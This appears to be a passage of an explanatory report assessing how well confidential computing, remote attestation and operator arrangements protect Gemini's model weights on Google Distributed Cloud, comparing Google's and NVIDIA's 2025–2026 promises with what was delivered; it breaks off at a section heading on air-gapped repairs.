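# Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud with confidential Blackwell GPUs: judging whether the model weights are protected

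## Model weights, confidential computing and Google Distributed Cloud

Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's Gemini models on servers in a customer's own data center. It serves organizations that are not allowed to send their data to an outside cloud. Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* gives patient records, financial transactions and classified government information as examples. Google, in turn, does not want anyone to copy its models. When Google and the chip designer NVIDIA announced the service in April 2025, they presented confidential computing as the answer to both concerns. Confidential computing is a hardware protection that keeps data and code unreadable to a machine's administrator while they are in use.

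### The conflict between model owner and data owner

Most customers use a commercial AI model through an application programming interface (API). They send a question over the internet, the developer's servers compute the answer, and the model stays on those servers. NVIDIA describes this as the way AI laboratories protect their models. However, it requires customers to send their data off their premises. Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that the only options for organizations that must keep data on their premises had been open-source models and tools, and that in most cases they had to put the software and hardware together themselves.

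Moving the model to the customer's site keeps the data in place but puts a copy of the model on someone else's disks. On an ordinary server, the platform operator, meaning whoever administers the physical machine, its firmware and its host software, can read everything in memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* names theft of the model by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. The customer also faces a risk, because it must give its most sensitive documents to a program that it did not write and probably cannot inspect, and that program could record them or send them out.

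*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that runs the machines. The model owner and the data owner each want secrecy without having to trust anyone else, and the service provider wants to be able to assure them that it cannot see what they are protecting. At a customer's own site, the data owner and the service provider can be one organization. In that case, Google is withholding the model from the organization that has physical access to the machine. The customer controls the network around the machine and can restrict what leaves the building, but once Google has shipped the model, it has no comparable control and must rely on contracts and the hardware.

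### What the weights are and what a thief would gain

A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculations it performs, and model weights, the learned numbers used in those calculations. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using very large amounts of text and other data. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the US research organization RAND (2024) treats them as the asset that results from all the spending on data, computing power and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

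Someone who steals the weights avoids all of that. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights' structure. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

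Two properties of model weights help a defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights form a discrete digital object that a company can isolate, whereas the know-how behind a model is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are also large. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. But size helps only if the developer monitors the ways data can leave. At a customer's site the customer owns the network and the drives, so the size of the weights gives Google little protection there.

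### Why encryption on disk and in transit is not enough

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use inside a processor. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. Google can encrypt the weights before they leave its premises, so anyone who intercepts the transfer or removes a drive from the server gets only scrambled bytes.

The weights are hard to protect while the model runs because the processor needs their actual values. To produce an answer, it turns the customer's input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, billions of times. If a weight is 0.5 and an input is 4, the processor has to get 2, which it cannot do if the 0.5 is encrypted in the ordinary way. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques, allows computing on data without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models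 require. The server must therefore decrypt the weights into memory. On an ordinary machine, the decryption key passes through the same memory, so an administrator who can read that memory can take the weights or the key. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this moment a critical exposure window.

### Trusted execution environments and confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing aims to close that window. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, usually with encrypted memory. The Consortium requires a TEE to give some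 assurance that no person or software outside it can view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. That includes the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

The protection has to be in hardware because each layer of a computer depends on the layers beneath it. A program that hides its memory using only software still depends on the operating system, which the administrator controls.

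A TEE can be as small as a single process, but Gemini uses a larger kind, the confidential virtual machine (CVM). A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one, the host, with others. In a CVM, the host cannot read the virtual machine's memory. Intel TDX is Intel's technology for building CVMs on server processors, and Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes it as combining isolation, memory encryption and hardware-based attestation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states that any component that can access readable weights, prompts or responses must be inside the protected area. For a large model, that includes the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, so protecting the main processor alone would not be enough.

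### A small example of attestation and key release

Even with isolation, Google cannot tell from a distance whether a machine is a real CVM running Google's software or an ordinary machine imitating one. Remote attestation provides that evidence through a report, signed by the hardware, that lets a distant party check which machine and software are running.

Suppose a software firm has a file of a thousand secret numbers and a short program that uses them to answer questions. A hospital wants to run the program on its own server. The firm encrypts the file, gives it to the hospital with the program, and keeps the key.

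1. The hospital's administrator starts the program in a CVM. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with a key that the host software cannot obtain.
2. During startup the hardware takes a measurement of the software. It computes a short fingerprint from the program's bytes, and changing even one byte would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The program contacts the firm's server and asks for the file key. The server replies with a random number that it has never used before.
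4. Inside the CVM the program creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that opens them. The hardware puts the public key, the random number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The firm's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the measurement equals the value the firm calculated from its own copy of the program.
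6. If everything matches, the server locks the file key with the public key and sends it. This is key release: handing over the decryption key only after attestation has succeeded.
7. The program opens the message with its private key and decrypts the file inside the CVM. The administrator still sees an encrypted file on the disk and encrypted contents in memory.

An administrator who wants the weights might first rewrite the program to save the key to disk, but this changes the measurement, so the server doesn't send the key. Sending an old report from a run of the unmodified program fails because the random number is wrong, and forging a new report requires the hardware's signing key. The administrator could also intercept the server's reply, but only the private key can decrypt it.

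*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how attestation systems fit together, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes the same arrangement among its use cases. A manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", and releases the model or its key only to a device that passes attestation. In its terms, the device is the attester and its signed report is evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party, here the server that holds the model or its key, acts on the result. The manufacturer's server is both verifier and relying party in this example, but different organizations can hold the two roles. The choice of verifier matters because a dishonest or careless one could approve a machine that should have failed.

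A matching measurement shows which program started, but a program with a flaw that leaks the weights would still pass every check. Attestation also describes only one moment, so a model owner who wants continuing assurance has to repeat it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several dangers that the protection does not cover, including side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use), physical attack, and a platform operator who switches the machine off. The Consortium aims only to make theft by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

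The customer benefits less from the arrangement than Google does. In the example, the firm chose the program and checks the measurement, so the hospital learns nothing about what the program does with its patients' records. NVIDIA lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the cases that are not protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say that a data owner must trust the model owner unless it can verify the software for itself. A customer that can't do so relies instead on controlling the network.

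### Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) extends Google's cloud software to sites outside Google's own data centers, and the two forms that matter for Gemini differ chiefly in their link to Google. GDC connected runs at the customer's site but stays online to Google, whose staff manage it remotely. Ordinary workloads can continue for up to seven days without that link, according to Google Cloud's *How Distributed Cloud connected works*. Each connected Gemini machine, however, also depends on a recurring online check with Google, called the heartbeat. According to Google Cloud, if the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the CVMs shut down until it resumes. GDC air-gapped runs with no connection to Google or the internet, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Its hardware arrives as complete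 racks, and staff carry the software in on portable storage, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google can therefore stop cooperating with a connected machine, while an air-gapped site must contain everything needed to decrypt and run the model.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GDC uses two successive generations of NVIDIA GPU, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper includes the H200, and Blackwell includes the B200 and the B300 (Blackwell Ultra). According to NVIDIA, both generations support confidential computing, which on the B200 and B300 covers up to eight GPUs at once and encrypts NVLink, the fast connection that GPUs in one server use to exchange data.

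### What a judge of the offer must establish

For GDC connected, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that CVMs and remote attestation protect both the weights and the customer's prompts in use. NVIDIA's documents go into more detail about how such systems work, but they describe a general design, and Google need not have followed it at every point. Anything about Gemini that rests only on NVIDIA's pages is therefore an inference. With that caution, someone deciding whether the weights are safe has to answer these questions:

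1. How much of what Google and NVIDIA promised in April 2025 did Google deliver, and on which GPUs?
2. Who owns, runs and repairs the machines, and so has the opportunity to tamper with them?
3. What path do the weights take from Google to the GPU, and where along it are they readable?
4. Who checks an air-gapped machine and releases its key, when no message can reach Google?
5. Could an owner with physical access to the hardware extract the weights or forge an attestation report?
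6. Which known flaws affect confidential GPUs, and how much speed does the protection cost?
7. How does the design compare with published security standards, and what do outside critics object to?

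## Comparing what was promised with what was delivered

By the end of October 2026, Google was offering Gemini on Blackwell GPUs in both forms of GDC, as it had promised in April 2025. But GDC connected got Blackwell more than six months late, and only as a preview. In June 2026, Google Cloud's public documentation for GDC connected still specified Hopper GPUs and only one model, from Google's lighter range. This matters for the weights because Google's clearest statement that it protects them is about GDC connected.

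### The announcements of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 Shirodkar, who runs GDC at Google, announced that Google would bring its "most capable models" to customers' own sites, starting with a public preview in the third quarter of that year. (Customers can try a preview before the vendor declares the product finished, or "generally available".) The models would run on Blackwell systems, which customers could buy from Google or another seller. Shirodkar quoted an NVIDIA executive who named two such systems available from Dell, the DGX B200 and the HGX B200.

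Shirodkar did not say which Gemini model GDC would get. He wrote that Gemini models in general can analyze "million-token contexts" (a context is all the text and other input that a model can take into account at once), but he did not promise that every version on GDC would do so. TechTarget pointed out at the time that Google had not mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released the month before, and that the million-token figure matched that model. A buyer could reasonably have expected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had not committed to supplying it.

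Shirodkar was also unclear about GDC air-gapped. He wrote at the start that Gemini "will be available" on GDC, and later that it "is available" on the air-gapped version. Google didn't declare general availability on that version until August, so "is available" was probably premature.

Google itself promised almost nothing about confidential computing. In Shirodkar's post, the term appears only in a quotation from the NVIDIA executive, who says the technology improves privacy and security. Sachin Gupta, a Google Cloud executive, mentioned Blackwell's confidential computing capabilities in NVIDIA's announcement, but only in general terms. The specific claims about protection came from NVIDIA, which supplies the GPUs, but Google decides how the product is built and writes the software that has to use the GPUs correctly.

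### Claims about customer data and claims about the model

In NVIDIA's announcement, Hecht made separate claims for the customer and for Google. For the customer, he wrote that confidential computing gives "technical assurance" that nobody can view or modify its prompts or the data it used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on one's own examples). For Google, he wrote that the technology secures "sensitive code in the Gemini models" against unauthorized access and leaks, and that model owners can also protect against tampering. He called the combination "dual-layer protection", which in context means that one technology serves both parties, not that two barriers surround one asset.

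The claims about the model are weaker than those about the prompts. Hecht stated flatly that outsiders cannot see the prompts, but he wrote only that model owners *can* protect their models, which leaves open whether Google does so in this product. Protection against tampering also does not necessarily prevent theft, because a thief can copy the weights without changing them.

A model's "code" is the program that loads the weights and carries out the calculations. Read literally, a promise to secure the code does not cover the weights, which a thief would most want. Hecht probably meant the whole model, since NVIDIA's general design protects code and weights together. But this is a guess, and neither Hecht nor Shirodkar used the word "weights".

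Part of NVIDIA's promise covered fine-tuning data, which, by Google's account, customers might never have to produce. Shirodkar recommended retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. He wrote that this removes the need for fine-tuning.

### How later texts described the protection of the model

Dell was more definite than either company, writing in May 2025 that both the models and the data stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". That effectively covers the weights, since a model in memory consists mostly of weights. However, Dell builds the servers and does not write the Gemini software.

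NVIDIA's later claims about Gemini were narrower. In a follow-up post, NVIDIA claimed protection for prompts and fine-tuning data but did not repeat its claim about the model. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* (April 2026), Buck again named only prompts and fine-tuning data, though he added that even the infrastructure's operators cannot see or alter them. In the next paragraph, he listed AI models among the things protected, but he was describing a different product, confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs in Google's public cloud.

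In a May 2026 post, NVIDIA also made different promises for different models. It wrote that confidential computing lets companies run frontier models on their premises without exposing "model IP [intellectual property] or data". For the models of SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, it promised to keep "model weights and enterprise data" protected. For Gemini, it promised customers a private confidential computing environment but did not mention weights.

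Google advertises a guide in its product documentation for GDC connected with the words "Protect model weights and prompt data in use". In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud still had the same wording on its documentation site for China. This is Google's most direct statement about protecting model weights, but it is a one-line description of a guide, does not mention GPUs, and covers only GDC connected.

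Differences in marketing language are weak evidence about engineering. Most readers of these announcements are potential customers, who care more about their own data than about Google's property, and this may fully explain NVIDIA's choice of words. The differences still matter to anyone relying on a supplier's promises, because a promise to protect prompts does not commit anyone to protecting the weights.

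### The releases from August 2025 to October 2026

In late August 2025, Google announced that Gemini was generally available on GDC air-gapped and in preview on GDC connected. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* quotes Google as saying it was bringing its "most advanced" models into the data center. According to CIO Dive, Google said organizations had long had to choose between modern AI and protecting their data, and added, "Today, that compromise ends."

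The same announcement listed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models, and Hopper and Blackwell as the GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) also reported both lists. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper range, and Pro is the more capable one. Google gave the lists for the platform as a whole, so a customer could not tell which model ran on which GPU, or in which form of GDC. In the version for Taiwan, Google added that it would introduce the service country by country and had not yet introduced it in Taiwan.

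Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) date the connected preview to 3 September. Google Cloud listed several known faults, including that model deployment could fail intermittently and that customers had to contact Google to disable a project. None of the faults concerns the protection of the weights, but they are typical of an early product.

On 22 April 2026, Sambi (2026) announced in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* a preview of "the latest Gemini Flash models" on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra for GDC connected customers, "joining our existing support" for air-gapped ones. The second phrase could mean that air-gapped sites already ran Gemini on Blackwell, or only that they already ran Gemini.

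The most recent release is for GDC air-gapped. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* on 30 October 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash and servers with the HGX B300, an assembly of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, had become generally available there. The B300 servers are meant to run both Gemini and open models.

The table lists these releases in order and includes the technical specification Google Cloud had published for the connected product as of 25 June 2026.

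| Date | Form of GDC | GPUs | Gemini models | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | Air-gapped | Hopper and Blackwell, listed for the whole platform | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, listed for the whole platform | Generally available | Google |
| Late August 2025 | Connected | As above | As above | Preview | Google |
| 3 September 2025 | Connected | Not stated | Not stated | Public preview | Google Cloud |
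| 22 April 2026 | Connected | Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | "Latest Gemini Flash models" | Preview | Sambi |
| May 2026 | Not stated, probably connected | Blackwell, in Dell XE9780 servers | "Gemini 3.0" | Preview | NVIDIA |
| 25 June 2026 | Connected | Eight H200 (Hopper) | 2.5 Flash with a 128k context | Published specification | Google Cloud |
| 30 October 2026 (date of report) | Air-gapped | B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 3.5 Flash | Generally available | Lagonsin |

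Some evidence suggests that customers are using the service. The Asian and African organizations that Google quoted in August 2025 spoke mostly of what Gemini on GDC would allow them to do. In April 2026, Sambi quoted the head of Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, as saying that the service had improved the company's manufacturing. He did not say which form of GDC or which GPUs the company uses.

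### Hopper hardware in the connected product

The June 2026 row does not fit the rows above it. Google had promised Blackwell from the start and had announced it for connected customers two months earlier, but Google Cloud specified a Dell XE9680 server with eight H200 GPUs, which are Hopper. The parts list in the May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* matches this, down to Dell's order number for the GPU assembly.

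Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* states that the customer buys and maintains the machine. The product runs only on a machine that exactly matches the certified configuration, including its H200 GPUs. Under the published rules, a customer who had bought a Blackwell server because of the April 2025 announcement could not have used it for this product.

The H200 specification probably dates from the first preview. Google Cloud described it as part of "this release", and in late June 2026 the only entry in the release notes was still the one from 3 September 2025. If so, Google delivered the preview it had promised for the third quarter of 2025, but on the older GPUs. Connected customers then got a Blackwell preview almost seven months after the quarter ended.

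Dell's dates moved in the same way. In an early version of its announcement, *A Partnership Made for Data Control*, Dell expected Gemini on GDC in the second half of 2025, on its XE9780 server with Blackwell GPUs. Google certified a different server, the XE9680. In a reworked version from 2026, Dell again expected the XE9780 "in the second half of this year", a year later than before and now with B300 GPUs.

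The specification is harder to reconcile with the Blackwell preview of April 2026. Google Cloud may have been slow to update its pages. Or the preview may have been open only to selected customers, who received separate instructions, while the public pages still described the H200 product. The announcements may also have come before the machines were available. In May 2026 NVIDIA wrote that Gemini was "now available in preview" on the XE9780, but Dell gave a date later in the year for that server. Both statements can be true if Dell meant general availability, although it did not say so. A small preview for selected customers seems to fit the evidence best, but this is an inference that Google's documentation does not confirm.

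It is also unclear when Blackwell GPUs first ran Gemini at an air-gapped site. In August 2025 Google listed A4 virtual machines, which use the B200, among those available on GDC. Eight months later Sambi presented A4 as a new addition to GDC and introduced the B200 and B300 among that day's "new infrastructure innovations". One of the two announcements must be imprecise about timing. NVIDIA's follow-up post is also inconsistent, with "can now be deployed" in a section heading and Blackwell described as "coming to" GDC in the text below. The first firm date for generally available Blackwell hardware on GDC air-gapped is therefore October 2026, when the B300 became generally available, although B200 machines may have been in use there earlier.

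The GPU generation affects how well the weights are protected, because NVIDIA's documented encryption of NVLink covers the B200 and the B300. A buyer should therefore check the exact GPU in the order rather than rely on an announcement that mentions Blackwell.

### Which models customers received

In August 2025 Google came close to keeping its promise of the "most capable models" by listing Gemini 2.5 Pro for GDC. It did not keep that promise on GDC connected, where the only model it supported in June 2026 was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "128k" in that model's name indicates a context of about 128,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the million that Shirodkar had advertised. Pro was presumably available only at air-gapped sites, or only to some customers.

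Contexts of more than a million tokens appeared again in Dell's May 2026 announcement, reproduced by IT-Online, as a feature of the Gemini 3 Flash models planned for the newer XE9780. The limit on the H200 machine may be smaller because a longer context takes up more GPU memory, but Google Cloud gives no reason in its specification.

Since then, Google has announced only Flash models for GDC, and not always the newest. Google had already released Gemini 3.6 Flash when Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on GDC air-gapped in October 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, 2026) announced the newer model on 21 July, and *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that two more models followed on 2 September. Some delay is to be expected at sites where staff have to carry new software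 in by hand.

The delay disappoints customers, but it also limits what Google could lose. Someone who extracted the weights from a connected machine in mid-2026 would have obtained an older Flash model, not the best model Google was running in its own data centers. That would still be a serious theft, and it would be more serious if GDC had newer models. Google has not said that it holds back its strongest models for this reason.

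### Which machines the protection claims cover

Google's promise of confidential computing on Blackwell matters most for the weights, and the evidence differs between the products. Google itself documents the CVMs, the remote attestation and the aim of protecting the weights for GDC connected on H200 GPUs. This is the best-documented case, but it doesn't use the Blackwell GPUs Google promised.

For GDC connected on Blackwell, the statements about protection come from the hardware suppliers. NVIDIA wrote that its confidential computing secures Gemini on the XE9780, and Dell wrote that models and data on that server stay encrypted in use, on both the main processors and the GPUs. Sambi did not mention confidential computing when announcing the Blackwell preview. Google requires this protection on the older machines and is unlikely to have dropped it on the newer ones. NVIDIA and Dell are in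 a position to know what their joint product contains, but neither controls how Google's software handles the weights.

The least information is available about GDC air-gapped. In August 2025 Google wrote that the platform supports confidential computing on the main processors, through Intel TDX, and on the GPUs, through NVIDIA's technology, to protect sensitive data from tampering and leaks. Google did not say that Gemini at an air-gapped site always runs in a CVM, and a particular installation may not use every feature the platform supports. The October 2026 release, as Lagonsin described it, included faster encryption for traffic between machines, which protects data in transit but not weights in a GPU's memory. A buyer of an air-gapped B300 system who wants Google's assurance that the weights are encrypted in use should therefore ask for it in writing.

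## Finding out who owns, runs and repairs the machines

In GDC connected, the customer owns and maintains the machine, while Google runs the software on it. In GDC air-gapped, Google supplies the hardware, and its contract terms indicate that Google must also operate any site that offers Gemini. In both cases, the machine is normally on the customer's premises. In a third arrangement, a partner hosts Gemini and may also own the machine. The best-documented partner is Cirrascale, a cloud provider in San Diego.

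Confidential computing should protect against the platform operator, but different organizations can control the physical machine, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware) and its host software. The table shows who is responsible for each task. "Not documented" marks a task, or part of one, that neither Google nor its partners have publicly assigned to anyone.

| Task | GDC connected | GDC air-gapped | Partner-hosted (Cirrascale) |
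|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Customer, directly from Dell | Google supplies the racks; the customer buys some other required hardware. Owner of the racks: not documented | Cirrascale or the customer |
| Housing | Customer | Customer | Cirrascale or the customer |
| Installing | Dell or the customer (hardware); Google technician (software) | Hardware provider delivers assembled racks; the site's operator sets them up | Cirrascale, according to a press report |
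| Host administration | Google (host software). Firmware and management controller after installation: not documented | Google, where the site offers Gemini (inferred from contract terms) | Not documented |
| Software updates | Google | Google, where the site offers Gemini (inferred) | New models come from Google over a private connection, or with a replacement server. Other updates: not documented |
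| Repair | Customer, through Dell's onsite service | Google or people it designates | Not documented |
| Disk replacement | Customer keeps failed drives. Rules for disposing of them: not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Physical access | Customer, Dell's repair staff and Google's technician | People the customer approves, and support staff | Whoever houses the machine (inferred). Rules for access: not documented |

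### Buying the connected machine

Google sells only the software for Gemini on GDC connected. According to Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*, the customer buys the server directly from Dell and then orders the software from a Google sales representative. Shirodkar had promised a wider choice of sellers.

A deployment is a single server that must match Google's parts list exactly. Google Cloud specifies eight H200 GPUs, two 64-core Intel processors, 2 terabytes of memory, eight 15.36-terabyte data drives and two smaller drives for the operating system. The machine weighs 113 kilograms, and Dell ships it without an operating system.

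In mid-July 2026 Google still offered this product only as a preview, in 15 countries. Customers were allowed to use it for evaluation and testing but not for commercial or production purposes, and they were not allowed to disclose the model's output to third parties.

### Installing Gemini on the connected machine

The customer carries out most of the installation that Google Cloud describes:

1. The customer has the server installed in its data center. The parts list includes ProDeploy Plus, a Dell installation service, and Dell wrote that its own service staff install the hardware.
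2. The customer temporarily runs the Ubuntu Linux operating system on the server and starts a validation tool that Google supplies. The tool runs with full administrator rights and needs the login for the server's management controller. After up to 15 minutes it produces a report, which the customer sends to Google.
3. The customer gives Google the server's service tag, identification codes from its data drives, and keys to an Intel service that attestation requires.
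4. A Google technician visits and installs Google's software, which replaces Ubuntu.
5. The customer creates endpoints, the network addresses to which its programs send questions for the model.

The validation tool lets Google check that the machine is suitable, but it cannot prove that nobody has tampered with the machine. The customer has full control of the hardware while the tool runs, and then sends Google the results. A dishonest administrator could edit the report, or change the firmware after the tool finishes. Google would have to catch such changes during the technician's visit or through attestation.

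The service tag is Dell's serial number for an individual server. The drive codes are Physical Security IDs (PSIDs), which the manufacturer prints on the drives' labels. The data drives encrypt their own contents with an internal key. Anyone who has a drive's PSID can reset that drive, which destroys the key and makes the contents unreadable. Google Cloud does not say why it requests the codes, but Google probably needs them so that its software can wipe the drives and take control of their encryption. The customer can also use the codes on the labels to erase the drives, which could interrupt the service but would not expose the weights.

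### Responsibility for the connected hardware

Google contradicts itself about who looks after this machine. It describes the machine as "dedicated Google-managed hardware" on the front page of the product's documentation, but makes the customer responsible for "procuring, deploying, and maintaining" it in the product overview.

The overview is the better guide because it states who is responsible for each task, and Google last updated it on 29 July 2026. It also matches Sambi's April 2026 description of GDC connected as a "Google-managed software lifecycle on your own hardware". Tarre (2026) reported the same division in August in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*. "Google-managed" therefore most likely refers to the software.

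On this reading, no single organization is the platform operator of a connected machine. Google administers the host software, and the customer controls the physical machine. The installation requirements do not make clear which of them should update the firmware. A customer that has to maintain the hardware might assume that it should, while Google might count firmware as part of the software it manages. This matters because manufacturers fix many flaws in confidential computing through firmware updates, and a machine that nobody updates would stay vulnerable.

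### What the parts list means for repair

Google's parts list includes 36 months of Dell support, with onsite service on the next business day, so a Dell technician may open the machine. The installation requirements do not call for anyone from Google to be present. The technician would have much the same opportunity as the customer's own staff to attach a device or swap a part. To protect the weights, Google therefore also has to trust Dell's repair staff and its supply of spare parts.

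The list does include a safeguard against tampering before installation. With Secured Component Verification, Dell records the server's parts in a signed certificate at the factory, so the buyer can check whether any were swapped in transit. This check is less useful after a repair, which can legitimately change the parts. Replacing a processor or main board may also disrupt attestation, because the new part has a different identity. The customer would then probably need Google's help to get Gemini running again, since Google Cloud directs customers to their Google representative when attestation fails.

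Another item on the list is "Keep Your Hard Drive", which lets the customer keep a failed drive that the manufacturer would normally take back when replacing it under warranty. This prevents confidential data from leaving the building on a broken disk. It also keeps any encrypted copy of the weights out of Dell's hands, but leaves that copy with the customer, from whom Google is withholding the model. The option therefore protects the customer's data more than the weights, which depend on their encryption. A customer could keep retired drives for years in the hope of decrypting them later, and the installation requirements contain no rule about destroying them.

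The most powerful item is the integrated Dell Remote Access Controller (iDRAC), a small separate computer inside the server that works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it to start or stop the server remotely, change its startup settings, install firmware and load a different operating system. Google Cloud requires the customer to connect the iDRAC to a separate network switch for managing the server.

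The customer has the iDRAC login when it runs the validation tool. Google has not documented whether its technician then changes the login, or who holds it afterwards. If the customer keeps it, the customer can alter firmware without opening the case. Altered firmware should not be enough to read a CVM's memory, and attestation should reveal the change, but it would let an attacker work underneath the host software that Google manages. An outsider with the login and network access to the controller could do the same. Anyone assessing a connected site should therefore ask who holds the login and which other computers can reach the controller.

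The list also includes a license for Dell's Secure Enterprise Key Manager, which lets the iDRAC unlock the drives with keys it fetches from a separate key server. If Google uses this feature, whoever runs the key server can unlock the drives, and only further encryption would then protect the weights on them. The installation requirements do not name a key server or its operator.

### Supplying an air-gapped site

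An air-gapped site needs at least three racks containing 22 servers, plus a fourth rack for the operators' own systems, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Racks*, a data sheet for software release 1.13.3. Only one of the 22 servers has GPUs, and these are Hopper-generation H100s. The data sheet does not list the B200 and B300 GPUs that Sambi announced for GDC in April 2026.

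According to Google Cloud, Google surveys the site, designs the system and sends a plan to a hardware provider, which ships the assembled racks. Sambi called the result "Google-supplied hardware". That does not necessarily mean Google still owns the racks, and its public terms do not make clear who does. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, customers must also buy some required hardware from vendors that Google designates.

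### Who may operate an air-gapped site

Google's publications differ on who can operate the system. Gallot (2025), in *Advancing sovereignty, choice, and security in the cloud for our customers*, wrote that Google, the customer or a Google partner can deploy and operate it. Google Cloud's 2024 guide *Fully air-gapped*, which uses the product's former name, also allows customers to operate it themselves. However, Google Cloud's product page, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, mentions only Google, a trusted partner or a combination of the two. Gupta and Haridas, in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, confirmed that a customer may choose a partner instead of Google.

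The choice matters because the operator has wide access. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes an "infrastructure operator group" whose work can range from setting up the hardware to running the system day to day. According to the 2024 guide, software upgrades at these sites include firmware and device drivers. One organization can therefore control both the firmware and the host software at an air-gapped site.

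The contract appears to leave Gemini customers little choice about who runs the machines. Under Google's service terms, last changed on 22 April 2026, the generative models on its agent platform are "only available as part of a Google-Operated Solution". Customers do not receive a license to the models, may use them only through Google's API, and may not download any part of them.

The natural reading of "Google-Operated Solution" is that Google runs the site, and that a customer who operates its own air-gapped system cannot have Gemini on it. But the service terms leave the definition to the customer's main agreement, so a partner might still be able to do the work under Google's direction.

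This arrangement helps to protect the weights because, if Google's staff administer the host, the customer's administrators have no routine access to the software beneath the CVM. It also suggests that Google does not want to rely on encryption alone at sites it cannot reach, although Google has not given this reason.

Google's operators cannot work from Google's own offices. Gupta and Haridas wrote that Google can neither access nor shut down an air-gapped customer's workloads remotely. According to the 2024 guide, operators manage the system from a separate operations center that connects to it directly, and they don't use Google's facilities.

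According to the product page, customers can customize the operators' citizenship and security clearances. Google has not published fixed requirements, so these presumably depend on each customer's contract and on national law. A defense ministry could require operators to be citizens of its country with clearances issued by its government. Google would then rely on people whom that government had vetted, and could perhaps dismiss, to protect its model from the same government.

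### The customer's duties at an air-gapped site

Under the Google Cloud service terms, the customer is responsible for physical security even where Google operates the system. Only "Designated Persons", meaning employees or agents with a legitimate need, may have physical access to machines and storage media that hold Google's models. The customer must provide secured rooms and building surveillance, have rules for escorting visitors, and track who has custody of the hardware. It must notify Google promptly if it learns of a breach.

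One clause requires the customer to ensure that only Designated Persons can copy, download or modify Google's models, which implies that some of the customer's staff can do so. The clause covers every Google model that is not open, and was probably written for simpler models, such as those for translation. The ban on downloading generative models applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary", so it should override this clause for Gemini.

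Google may suspend or end the customer's use of its models if the customer neglects these duties. But Google can't enforce a suspension remotely at an air-gapped site, so it would need the on-site operators or the customer's cooperation. The contract should deter a company that wants to keep doing business with Google. It gives much less protection against an intelligence agency that secretly copies a model, because Google might never find out.

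### Repairs and updates at an air-gapped site

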